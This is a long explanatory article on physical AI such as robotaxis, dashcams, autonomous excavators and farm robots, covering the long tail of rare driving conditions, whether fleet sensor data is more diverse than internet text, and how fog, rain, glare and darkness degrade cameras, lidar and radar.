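# The long tail of real-world sensor data: how physical AI learns from rare conditions and how it is tested before deployment

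## What are physical AI, cloud AI and the long tail?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that uses data from its own sensors to act in the physical world or to warn a person who acts there. Driverless taxis, mining trucks and farm robots are examples. Cloud AI, such as a chatbot, runs in data centres and works mainly on text, images and code sent to it over a network. Most of what a physical AI system records is routine, such as dry road or level soil. Much of its risk comes from many other situations that are each rare, such as a flooded lane, a closed ramp or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers collectively call these situations the long tail.

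"Physical AI" has no settled definition, as *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges. The monograph proposes that a physical AI system must perceive the state of its surroundings, keep some representation of how things there relate and what its own actions would cause, act through a physical interface, and use feedback from the result. The origin of the data does not matter, so a program that sorts photographs of real streets is still "digital AI", the monograph's nearest term to cloud AI. IBM's *What is physical AI?* credits Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, with popularizing the term "physical AI", and companies that sell chips, trucks and software in the field now use it freely.

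### A taxi, a dashcam and an excavator

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. The American company Waymo says its robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Each car carries several kinds of sensor, and an onboard computer steers, brakes and picks the lane.

A dashcam does much less. SiliconANGLE's *Motive debuts AI Dashcam Plus to help logistics fleet operators avoid collisions* (2026) describes a device that sits on a lorry's windscreen and has a two-lens forward camera for judging depth, two motion sensors, a satellite positioning unit and a chip that runs the AI models. Those models detect cars that drive too close and unsafe lane changes. IEEE Spectrum reported that similar, driver-facing cameras from Motive, Samsara and Nauto sound an alert at signs of drowsiness and can contact the fleet manager if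 the driver carries on.

Under the Shanghai definition, the dashcam is a component of physical AI rather than a complete system, because it doesn't control the brakes and relies on the lorry driver to act. The broader definition includes it because its models face the same glare, rain and odd traffic as a robotaxi's, and a missed warning can lead to the same crash. Claims about how well such cameras work need care, though. According to a notice on the product page for Motive's *AI Dashcam*, an arbitrator ruled "literally false" the company's claims that benchmark tests had shown its camera to be three to four times better than Samsara's at detecting unsafe driving.

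On construction sites, the example is an excavator with nobody in the cab. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, reported that the start-up Bedrock had put such machines to work on projects in Texas and Nevada, clearing earth and preparing the ground for foundations. In an earlier trial in Phoenix, with human supervision, a rack on top of the cab held lidar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. Building sites are closed to the public, but Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, told Oitzman that water trucks drive up while the excavator is digging and that the machine has to react.

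### Where the model learns and where it runs

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, against a large collection of examples. The trained model then turns new inputs into outputs, which is called inference. Cloud AI does both in data centres. The chip designer Arm describes physical AI as usually training in a data centre and then running on the machine itself, with data from the field used to improve the next version. NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* puts a stage of simulation and checking between training and running on the machine.

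The model runs on the machine to avoid delay. Motive's product leader told the trade magazine FleetOwner that a driver about to hit another vehicle needs the warning in real time, so the analysis happens inside the camera housing. The dashcam also relies on the cloud, sending the same video to a remote server so that managers can use it later to coach the driver.

Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its best models are too big to make decisions in real time on a vehicle. It trains these large "teacher" models first, then uses a technique called distillation to train smaller "student" models that reproduce their behaviour and drive the car.

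Physical AI and cloud AI also overlap in their training data. Torc, a developer of driverless trucks, contrasts physical AI with a digital AI that learned from the internet. Yet part of Waymo's system is a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then adjusted it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model signals that the car should turn round or take another route. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares its main title with the Shanghai monograph, describes similar models that connect knowledge from images and text to a robot's movements. The source of the training data is therefore a poor way to tell physical AI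 from cloud AI, and whether sensor data is more varied than internet data is a separate question. What happens to the output distinguishes the two more reliably.

### What changes when the output is an action

A chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer is merely slow, but a delay in a moving vehicle can make a correct warning out of date. A lorry at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres every second, so if a warning arrives a second late, the gap ahead may already have shrunk by up to 25 metres. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's surroundings also keep changing while its computer works, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the arm reaches it.

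A physical system is also hard to reset. The Shanghai monograph notes that programmers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but a spilled chemical or a damaged part may take a lot of work to put right, if it can be put right at all. This makes practice harder too, since each real attempt uses up time, equipment and often a person's attention, and a failed attempt may leave the machine in a situation where its original plan no longer works.

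Physical AI's mistakes can also injure people. IBM observes that a person can choose whether to act on a language model's wrong prediction, whereas a self-driving car that misjudges the speed of the car in front can cause a catastrophe. The contrast is weaker for software agents that run code or send payments without asking anyone. Unlike a collision, though, some of their mistakes can be undone, since engineers can often restore a database from a backup.

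Finally, a physical AI system's actions change what its sensors record next. When a robotaxi brakes, the car behind it brakes too, and the next camera image shows the results. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it affects how they build and test a system.

### From sensors to steering

Most driverless vehicles combine three sensors. Cameras record colour and lettering, so they can pick out traffic lights and road signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves to measure how fast objects are moving, and works better than cameras in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo argues that large-scale driverless service needs all three, and says the industry has long debated whether cameras alone are enough.

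Software must then turn the readings into movement. The traditional design splits this job into steps, as Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E*, a paper from Waymo. Perception identifies and locates what is around the vehicle, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning chooses a path. Engineers can inspect the result of each step. For example, if the car brakes for a drifting plastic bag, the perception record may show that the software labelled the bag as an animal.

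The alternative is an end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. It needs fewer hand-made labels for intermediate steps and tends to improve as developers add data. Bedrock uses one for its excavators. The drawback is that it is hard to see why such a model chose a given path. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made this argument against rival companies in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), adding that even the largest AI models still "hallucinate", or produce confident errors. He has a commercial stake in the argument, since Axios noted that a long and expensive race would reward Waymo's head start. Waymo's design is also closer to its rivals' than his criticism suggests. The company trains its main model end to end, but the model also produces a readable list of objects and road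 features, and separate software checks each proposed path against traffic law and the limits of physics. Much of the dispute is about whether anything independent checks the path before the car follows it.

Developers test these systems in two ways. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded data and proposes a path, which evaluators compare with the path the vehicle took or with paths that human experts preferred. The surroundings do not react to the proposed path, and Waymo likens the test to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the system's actions change what happens next, so if the car swerves, the simulated traffic around it responds.

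### Who is driving, and where

The standard vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The most important division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the technology assists the driver. The car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains the driver even when not paying attention. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. At level 3, a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, nobody has to, and SAE's summary chart (2021) gives a local driverless taxi as the example.

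The dashcam has no level because the standard excludes systems that only warn. The excavator on a closed site has none either, because the standard covers roads open to the public. The underlying distinction still applies to both machines. When a system only warns or assists, a person is present who can catch a rare case that the software misses, whereas a driverless machine has nobody in the seat to do so.

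Developers limit the problem by stating where and when a system will operate. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), can include limits on geography, traffic, speed and road type, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018). One feature might work only in motorway traffic jams, and another in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the ODD as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. The ODD also sets the scope for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company can exclude snow from the ODD by keeping its cars parked when snow is forecast, but it cannot exclude events it can't predict, such as a mattress falling off the van in front.

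When a driverless system cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. It may also get remote assistance, in which a person answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the person takes over all of the driving. Bedrock's excavators also contact a person when they get stuck.

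### The shape of the tail

A curve can show how often each kind of driving situation occurs, with the most common on the left and the rarest on the right. It starts high, with situations like following another car down a straight road, then falls steeply and runs far to the right, close to zero but never reaching it. That low stretch is the tail. Each situation in it hardly matters by itself, but there are so many that together they make up a substantial share of what can go wrong.

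Researchers disagree about where the tail begins. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents a collection of difficult driving scenes, ranks situations by how often they occur in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset. It starts the tail after the most common situations, which together make up 80 per cent of the total. Because 88 per cent of the nuScenes scenes take place by day, night driving falls in the tail. Xu and colleagues used a much stricter definition. They searched driving logs for the few clips worth keeping, a process called data mining, and after human review they counted only about 0.03 per cent of some 6.4 million miles as long-tail driving. Their examples include a flock of birds and a falling scooter. A "long-tail" score on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the other.

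The number of different rare situations matters as much as how often they occur. Philip Koopman (2018), a self-driving safety engineer, illustrated this with two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A passenger would meet surprises equally often in both, but fixing one kind removes 1 per cent of the danger in the first world and only 0.001 per cent in the second. Koopman suspected that real roads are more like the second world, which has the heavier tail, though he put a question mark beside the idea on his slide.

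How rare an event is also depends on how much driving is observed. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher showed a junction where the light was red and a traffic controller was waving cars through. The researcher said that one person might never see this in a lifetime of driving, but that Waymo's fleet encounters such situations very often.

An edge case is a single rare or extreme situation that a system may not be ready for. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. An out-of-distribution input is one that differs statistically from the training data, whether or not it is rare in the world. If developers collected all their driving data on sunny days, ordinary rain would be out of distribution. A malfunction, by contrast, involves a broken part that a technician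 can find and replace, such as a camera cable that has worked loose and made the picture go black.

People often argue over which label fits. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman complains that companies use "edge case" to excuse embarrassing incidents. To prevent this, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. It follows, he argues, that every mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case. This definition removes the excuse, but it is so broad that it no longer separates a rare object, such as a disco ball, from a common condition, such as rain, and Koopman accepts that some will object. Safety engineers have a more exact term, "functional insufficiency", for a shortfall in what a system can perceive or decide when nothing in it is broken. Functional insufficiencies are the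 subject of a standard known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

Such a shortfall can appear in an ordinary scene. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car may still pull away too soon, even with every sensor working perfectly.

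## Is data from vehicles and job sites really more diverse than internet data?

Waymo classed only about 0.03 per cent of the miles it searched as long-tail driving, yet companies that sell physical AI often present their recordings as uniquely rich in rare events. In *Physical AI and the Emergence of Generalized Edge Intelligence*, Agrawal and Julian (2026) claim that every mile "adds rare long-tail data" that simulation cannot replicate. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, given Waymo's figure. Agrawal and Julian, who founded the dashcam maker Netradyne, call the result a "deployment moat", meaning a lead that rivals can't easily copy.

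Other versions of the claim are about fit or quantity rather than diversity. In EE World's *The two problems standing between robots and the real world*, Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, argues that the internet supplied most of the data for language models, whereas a robot needs training data that matches its body, task and surroundings. Computer Weekly's *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* describes real-world robot data as far scarcer than internet text.

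Data for robots that handle objects is indeed scarce. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks is 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Driving data is more plentiful, and Netradyne says its cameras have covered billions of miles. But a large collection can still be repetitive, so these figures don't show how varied the data is.

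"Diverse" could refer to the number of concepts in the data, the number of combinations of conditions, the differences between sensors and places, or how quickly things change. Internet data covers far more concepts than data from vehicles and job sites. The two are closer on the other measures, and on some of them the physical world is more varied than the recordings companies have made of it.

### The internet covers more concepts

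The internet covers many subjects that road cameras don't record, such as contract law and Finnish grammar. Even on driving, a fleet may collect little data about some things that the internet covers well. A robotaxi could drive for years without passing a carnival float, while the web has many photographs and descriptions of them. This is a good reason for developers to start with models trained on internet data, as Waymo did when it built its vision-language model from Gemini.

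Internet text also has a long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following steep power laws, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. In a simple power law, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third appears a third as often, and so on. If a million items followed that pattern, the top thousand would account for about half of all mentions.

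Language models have trouble with facts that rarely appear in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) took factual questions with known answers and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models answered correctly more often when they had seen more of these documents, and the paper found evidence that the link was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data.

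Internet data therefore has a long tail too, but the remedy differs. The same researchers found that a model depended less on its training data when it could retrieve relevant documents while answering. A chatbot can look up an obscure birthday this way, but a car can't look up the depth of the water ahead.

### How 39 values make 21,600 combinations

The industry can make a better argument from combinations of conditions. Suppose an engineer describes each driving scene by five conditions, each with a handful of possible values. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

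| Condition | Number of values | Commonest value | A rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 6 | Clear, 70% | Fog, 1% |
| Light | 5 | Daylight, 75% | Unlit night, 5% |
| Road surface | 6 | Dry asphalt, 80% | Standing water, 1% |
| Layout | 12 | Straight road, 50% | Roundabout, 2% |
| Other road users | 10 | Cars only, 60% | Horse and rider, 0.1% |

The five conditions have 6 × 5 × 6 × 12 × 10 = 21,600 possible combinations, or cells. A log of a million scenes would average about 46 scenes per cell, but the scenes are not spread evenly. If the conditions were independent, the most common cell (a clear day on a dry, straight road with only cars) would hold 12.6 per cent of the log, or 126,000 scenes. The cell that combines all five rare values would occur once in ten billion scenes, so the log would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

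Real conditions are correlated. Heavy rain and standing water often occur together, so some cells fill faster, while other cells are nearly impossible. Most scenes in the log would still fall into a few cells, and the problem gets worse as the description gets finer. A sixth condition with ten values would produce 216,000 cells for the same million scenes.

This arithmetic is weak evidence that sensor data is more diverse than internet data, because multiplying possibilities produces enormous numbers for text too. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 100 million trillion different five-word strings. Most are nonsense, but the meaningful ones would still far outnumber 21,600.

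What a model must learn depends on whether the conditions interact. If fog, darkness and a roundabout each had a separate effect, a model could learn the 39 individual values in the table and work out the combinations. Julian Sanchez, a director at the farm-machinery maker Deere, relies on a similar assumption. He says in TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* that nobody can program software for every condition, but that AI is "great at interpolating" between the examples it has seen. Deere says its weed sprayer, which uses cameras to tell crops from weeds, was used on five million acres in 2025.

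Interpolation is less dependable when two ordinary conditions produce something that neither produces alone. In one of Agrawal and Julian's own examples, glare off a wet windscreen requires both water and a strong light. In another, a stop sign on an angled side road may be plainly visible from the main road, where it doesn't apply. Sun, water and stop signs are all common in any driving log, so counting concepts would not reveal a gap. Agrawal and Julian give no measurements of how often such interactions cause a trained model to fail.

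### What people leave out and vehicles keep

People choose what to write about and photograph, but a vehicle's cameras record whatever is in front of them. A robotaxi may film an empty lane for twenty minutes, a scene hardly anyone posts pictures of.

Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two examples from a 2013 study by Gordon and Van Durme. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news reports mention plane crashes far more often. Writers also seldom mention that grass is green, because they assume readers know. The labels people attach to images show a similar bias.

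*The World of an Octopus* (2021) explains why text often leaves out obvious facts by citing the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation, under which speakers don't usually say what their listeners already know. The researchers asked people what colours various objects are and compared the answers with the colours mentioned in large collections of text. On most of their measures, the text was a worse guide to objects with one typical colour than to objects that come in several, because people have less reason to mention a colour that is obvious.

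According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text underrepresents common events and overrepresents rare ones. This counts against the industry's claim, because people favor the unusual when they choose what to put on the internet, while a driving log records everything unfiltered. A random hour of a fleet's recordings will probably contain less variety than a random hour of reading from the web.

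The filter is a problem for anyone building a driving system, which needs accurate estimates of how often things happen. A model that learned about roads only from news reports might greatly overestimate how often cars crash. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models amplify the bias in their training text, but the results for models such as PaLM and GPT-3 suggested that very large ones can overcome some forms of it. Colour is a simple test, however, and doing well on it doesn't show that a model can estimate how often a parked car's door swings open.

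What interests people is also a poor guide to what confuses a machine. Passers-by will photograph a man carrying a disco ball, but they are unlikely to photograph worn lane paint on wet concrete under a low sun, or describe it online, even though it could give a car more trouble. Vehicle recordings capture rare but dull conditions like this, which the internet largely lacks, though the footage is scattered among many hours of empty lane.

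### Moving to another country or another camera

A word is the same string of characters on every computer, so text from one source can train a model for use almost anywhere. Sensor data transfers less easily because it depends on the sensor and where it is mounted. Mounting a camera half a metre higher shifts every object in the picture, and a lidar with fewer beams records a sparser outline of the same parked car.

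Klinghoffer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, studied models that turn camera images into a map of the road seen from above. They found that slight changes in a camera's height, depth or angle after training caused large drops in accuracy.

A car detector used outside the country where it was trained can score less than half as high as one trained locally. In *ST3D*, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a lidar-based detector on Waymo's American recordings and tested it on KITTI, a public dataset from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector finds cars without raising false alarms. A car counted as found only if the detector's three-dimensional box closely overlapped the true one. The American-trained detector scored about 27, while the same design trained on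 the German data scored about 73. When the researchers ignored height and compared the boxes from above, the scores were about 68 and 83. The American-trained detector was evidently finding many of the cars but drawing their boxes badly.

Differences in car size explained much of the gap. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, had already found that these regional differences were the main obstacle to moving detectors between such datasets. They proposed a simple correction based on the average car size in the new region. In Yang and colleagues' test, that correction alone raised the score from about 27 to about 59. The American and German vehicles also carried different lidars, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to geography alone.

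A large drop in performance when a model moves to a new place is therefore weak evidence that the place contains many new things, since one wrong assumption about car length can cause most of the drop. It is better evidence that the original data was narrow. A fleet usually carries the same sensors in the same positions on every vehicle, so its recordings are more uniform than internet photographs, which millions of people take with different cameras from many heights and angles. Sensor setups differ between fleets, and no single company's log captures that variety.

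This uniformity can also cause problems when a company changes its own machines. Suthen Thomas Paradatheth, chief technology officer of the ride-hailing company Grab, said at the conference covered by Computer Weekly that robots are harder to update than cloud software, especially if a fleet needs new sensors. After such a change, the company's older recordings may no longer match the data its machines collect.

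### Building sites, fields and greenhouses

Public roads have lanes, kerbs and standard signs, so one road is a rough guide to the next. Job sites such as building sites and mines have far fewer of these features, and the work changes the ground, so a track that a truck used on Monday may be a trench by Wednesday. Mud covers camera lenses and the edges of haul roads, and dust hides whatever is behind it. An excavator changes its outline every time it moves its arm. Workers crouch, carry sheets of material and stand a few metres from moving machines, in positions that would be unusual on a street. However, speeds are low and the site's owner can control who comes in.

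Little public data exists from such places. *Excavating in the Wild* (Hagmanns et al., 2024) released 5,000 labelled frames recorded by a robotic excavator and a four-legged robot, adding to 10,000 already collected from an off-road vehicle. The researchers did this because very few datasets covered unstructured outdoor ground, and even fewer covered machines other than cars. Outsiders therefore have little data for checking a company's claims about its excavators.

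On farms, even finding the machine's own position may be difficult. Many field machines use RTK-GPS, which corrects satellite positioning with data from a fixed station and can be accurate to a few centimetres in the open. Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024) report that it suffers from multipath error under a crop canopy. Some signals bounce off plants or other objects before they reach the receiver, and the delay makes the receiver misjudge its distance from the satellite. The rows in their work were only about 0.75 metres apart, which left little room for mistakes. Lidar was not an easy substitute because leaves and stems on all sides cluttered its measurements.

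Their answer was a camera system that learned to pick out a few meaningful points in the image and steer by them. They deployed it on several robots that plant cover crops beneath the standing crop, over 25 kilometres in total. That is a short distance by driving standards, but the work identifies a specific fault in each sensor, which most company accounts don't. Dense leaves and narrow rows also interfere with satellite guidance in vineyards and orchards, and equipment makers are responding. Morrison (2026), in *Hexagon targets satellite blind spots with vision-based vineyard steering*, reports that Hexagon plans to sell a camera-based steering system for vineyards and orchards from 2027.

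Crops also change faster than most things a language model has to learn. Most sentences on old web pages still mean what they did, even if the pages are out of date. Mondaq's *From The Factory Floor To The Greenhouse* (2026) points out that a tomato plant in a greenhouse grows in a different direction every day and its leaves cast moving shadows. To deal with this, researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands have built a simulated greenhouse that can generate thousands of variations of one plant by changing its height, the angle of its leaves and the position of its fruit within ranges measured on real plants. So at least some of the variety on farms is regular enough to simulate, contrary to what Agrawal and Julian suggest.

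The strongest testimony on the other side comes from Vibhor Sood, head of engineering at Burro, an American company whose wheeled robots carry loads outdoors. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, Sood (2026) writes about eight years of field data and lists sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that no simulation predicted. The two accounts of greenhouses are compatible, because a simulation varies only what its builders thought to measure.

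Burro's fleet has worked in a range of climates, and the company lists central Texas summers, tropical storms in Florida and sub-zero temperatures in the American Northeast. Burro advertises more than 750 robots, over 200,000 autonomous miles and over a million hours of real-world data. If the miles and hours describe the same work, the average speed is about 0.2 miles an hour, roughly a fifteenth of walking pace, so the robots must have spent most of that time standing still or barely moving. Much of the data is therefore probably the same view of the same row. On another page, Sood assures customers that Burro has "seen, and fixed, the infinite problems" that they will meet on their sites, which cannot be literally true.

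Some problems on job sites come from conditions that nobody thought to list. Dusty Robotics makes a robot that prints building plans on the floors of construction sites to show crews where the walls and pipes go. According to *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius), the company's engineers scattered debris from real sites across the office floor and wore hard hats and gloves while they tested. On an early job in San Francisco, the robot's Wi-Fi became too slow to use because of interference from home networks in the 30-storey residential building next door. Dusty had to redesign the robot after another customer asked about marking the floor beside the walls, which it couldn't reach because its printer sat in the middle.

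More video from the office would not have revealed either problem. The 21,600 cells in the driving example depend on the engineer choosing the right five conditions, and a grid for a building site would probably have left out the neighbours' Wi-Fi.

Indoor work can be more regular, and some companies choose their sites for that reason. Galbot says it has put more than 1,000 robots into shops, logistics facilities and pharmacies in China. Its chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, told the conference that robots do well in known or partly structured places but struggle in unfamiliar ones, so the company is starting with partly structured places. Even repetitive tasks vary somewhat. Chef Robotics, whose robotic arms scoop rice into meal trays, finds that a slight change in temperature can alter how an ingredient behaves.

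### Where the claim holds

The industry's claim is sound for the situations a machine must handle. Conditions combine in more ways than any log can cover, some of them interact, and nobody has a complete list of them. Text also has an immense number of combinations, but a chatbot can ask the user what a strange sentence means, whereas a moving car has to respond to a strange scene before its system has reliably identified what is there.

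Recordings from vehicles and job sites cover fewer concepts than the internet and are far more repetitive, and a single fleet records from only a few camera positions. They are valuable because they match the machine that will use them, and because a small share of the footage shows conditions that people don't bother to write about. To show that its data is diverse, a company would have to report how many different situations the data contains and how well a model trained on it performs at a site that isn't in the data, because total miles and hours don't measure either.

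Part of what companies call diversity is really a difference in how serious a mistake would be. Talla puts the reliability that a self-driving vehicle needs at six to eight "nines", where six nines means 99.9999 per cent, and that of a mobile robot in a fairly forgiving warehouse at two or three. These are rules of thumb, and EE World doesn't specify whether they apply to each mile, each hour or each decision. The same rare case can therefore matter little in one system and be a serious problem in another. A developer aiming for two nines can ignore a situation that turns up once in 100,000 attempts, but if the target is six nines, a system that fails every time in that situation would exceed the allowed failure rate tenfold.

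## How do weather, light and road surface defeat sensors and software?

Fog, low sun and wet roads are familiar to every driver, but each makes up only a small share of a fleet's recordings. They also degrade those recordings. A better-trained model could identify an unfamiliar object, such as a disco ball or a carnival float, from a clear picture. But a picture taken straight into the sun may contain no trace of the pedestrian ahead, in which case more training wouldn't help the model detect the pedestrian from that picture.

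Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi, which carries cameras, lidar and radar, detected floodwater on a road in Texas but kept driving.

### What each condition does to each sensor

How much particles in the air interfere with a sensor depends largely on their size compared with the wavelength it uses. Visible light and the near-infrared light of a lidar have wavelengths of around a thousandth of a millimetre. Fog droplets are typically ten or more times larger and scatter both. Most car radars use radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, so rain weakens radar more than fog does, though seldom enough to hide a nearby car.

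Rain often degrades a camera's image most when it lands on the glass in front of the lens. A single drop bends the light and smears part of the picture until a wiper or an air jet clears it. Wet asphalt also mirrors headlights and traffic signals, so the software has to distinguish reflections from real lights. Lidar loses points in the rain because a wet road reflects much of each pulse away from the sensor. Drops close to the sensor can also produce stray points.

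Snow hides lane markings and kerbs from cameras, and snowbanks change the shape of the roadside, so lidar measurements may no longer match a stored map. Falling flakes also create many false lidar points. Radar works fairly well in dry falling snow, but wet snow packed onto its cover can block the signal.

Low sun mainly affects cameras and does not affect radar. Each camera pixel can register only so much light, and beyond that limit it turns plain white, whatever is in front of it. Lidar filters out most sunlight, but light at the laser's wavelength still gets through and adds noise, which shortens the lidar's range.

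At night a camera must either lengthen its exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify a weak signal, which adds grain. Lidar emits its own light and radar emits its own radio waves, so both work about as well in the dark as by day, though neither records colour.

Dust scatters light much as fog does, and it settles on lenses. On a haul road, a thick cloud of dust behind a truck can reflect enough lidar pulses to resemble a solid object. The software must then either brake for what may be only dust or drive through it and risk hitting something on the other side.

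Radar seems to perform best in most of these comparisons, but its low resolution makes it hard to separate two objects side by side at the same distance. It also picks up strong echoes from bridges, signs and manhole covers. To stop cars braking for these, developers have often programmed the system to discount echoes from stationary objects, but this can also cause it to ignore a broken-down car.

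### Thirty metres of fog

Fog hides an object by reducing its contrast, which is the difference in brightness between the object and its background. The share of contrast that remains at a distance *d* is exp(−*b* × *d*), where *b* measures how strongly the fog scatters and absorbs light. If visibility means the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains, *b* is about 3.9 divided by the visibility.

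In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, *b* is 0.078 per metre. For a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, exp(−0.078 × 30) is about 0.10, so a camera gets roughly 10 per cent of the contrast it would get in clear air. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so the lidar gets 0.10 × 0.10, or about 1 per cent, of the signal it would get in clear air.

| Visibility | Contrast left for a camera at 30 m | Signal left for a lidar at 30 m |
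|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10% | 1% |
| 100 m | 31% | 10% |
| 200 m | 56% | 31% |

A lidar may still register 1 per cent of a strong return, such as one from a number plate, because it compares the faint echo with near-darkness at its own wavelength. The table's figures therefore don't mean that lidar is ten times worse than a camera. The lidar would lose sight of a dark coat much sooner. The fog also reflects some of the pulse straight back, and this false echo arrives before the real one. At night the camera loses much of its advantage, because it depends on light from the car's own headlights, which must also travel through the fog to the object and back.

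Whether 30 metres is enough depends on the car's speed and the road surface. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and its system takes half a second to react. On dry asphalt, it might slow by 7 metres per second every second and stop in about 21 metres. On a wet road, slowing by 4 metres per second every second, it would need 31 metres and would hit the pedestrian just before stopping. On ice, slowing by 1 metre per second every second, it would need more than 100 metres.

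The simplest defence is to slow down. With those assumptions, a car that can reliably detect a pedestrian at 30 metres on the wet road should go no faster than 49 kilometres an hour. If fog cuts reliable detection to 15 metres, the limit falls to 33. But the system has to estimate both its sensors' current range and the available grip, and grip is hard to measure from a distance. Thin ice can look just like wet asphalt, and wheel slip reveals it only once the car is on it.

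### Tests with spray, fog and dark clothing

In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested how simulated rain affects driver-assistance systems in four ordinary cars. It sprayed water onto the part of the windscreen that the systems' cameras look through. The cars then approached a stationary vehicle and had to brake by themselves. They hit it in 17 per cent of runs at 25 miles an hour and in 33 per cent at 35. In a separate lane-keeping test, they strayed out of the lane 69 per cent of the time. Because the spray was aimed at the glass, these results mostly reflect the effect of water on the cameras' view. Real rain would also have made the road slippery.

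Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, tested whether combining several sensors improves detection in bad weather. They drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera, then trained a detector on only the clear-weather recordings. The detector gave more weight to the sensors that supplied more information in each part of the scene. In fog and snow, which were absent from its training data, it outperformed detectors that used one sensor and detectors that combined sensors in a fixed way. So at least some of the performance loss in bad weather can be avoided without first collecting data from every kind of bad weather.

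More sensors don't guarantee a better result, though. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published a test of automatic braking in the dark. Three cars drove towards a dummy pedestrian at 25 miles an hour. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5, which both combine a camera with radar, hit the dummy in more than 80 per cent of runs. A Subaru Forester, which relied on a pair of forward cameras, avoided it in every run but one. The Honda and the Mazda performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers notice a pedestrian. The test shows how much depends on the software that interprets the sensor data, but it can't settle which sensors are best because it involved only three models and no fog.

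### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla is the main company relying on cameras alone. It began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly all of Tesla's rivals used radar and lasers as well as cameras, and that critics thought Tesla's cars lacked the right sensors for full self-driving.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software must decide which reading to use when they disagree. Such disagreements can be hard to resolve. If a camera shows a clear road but radar detects an object 40 metres ahead, the object may be a stopped car or a metal sign above the lane, and a car that brakes for every such echo will brake for many signs.

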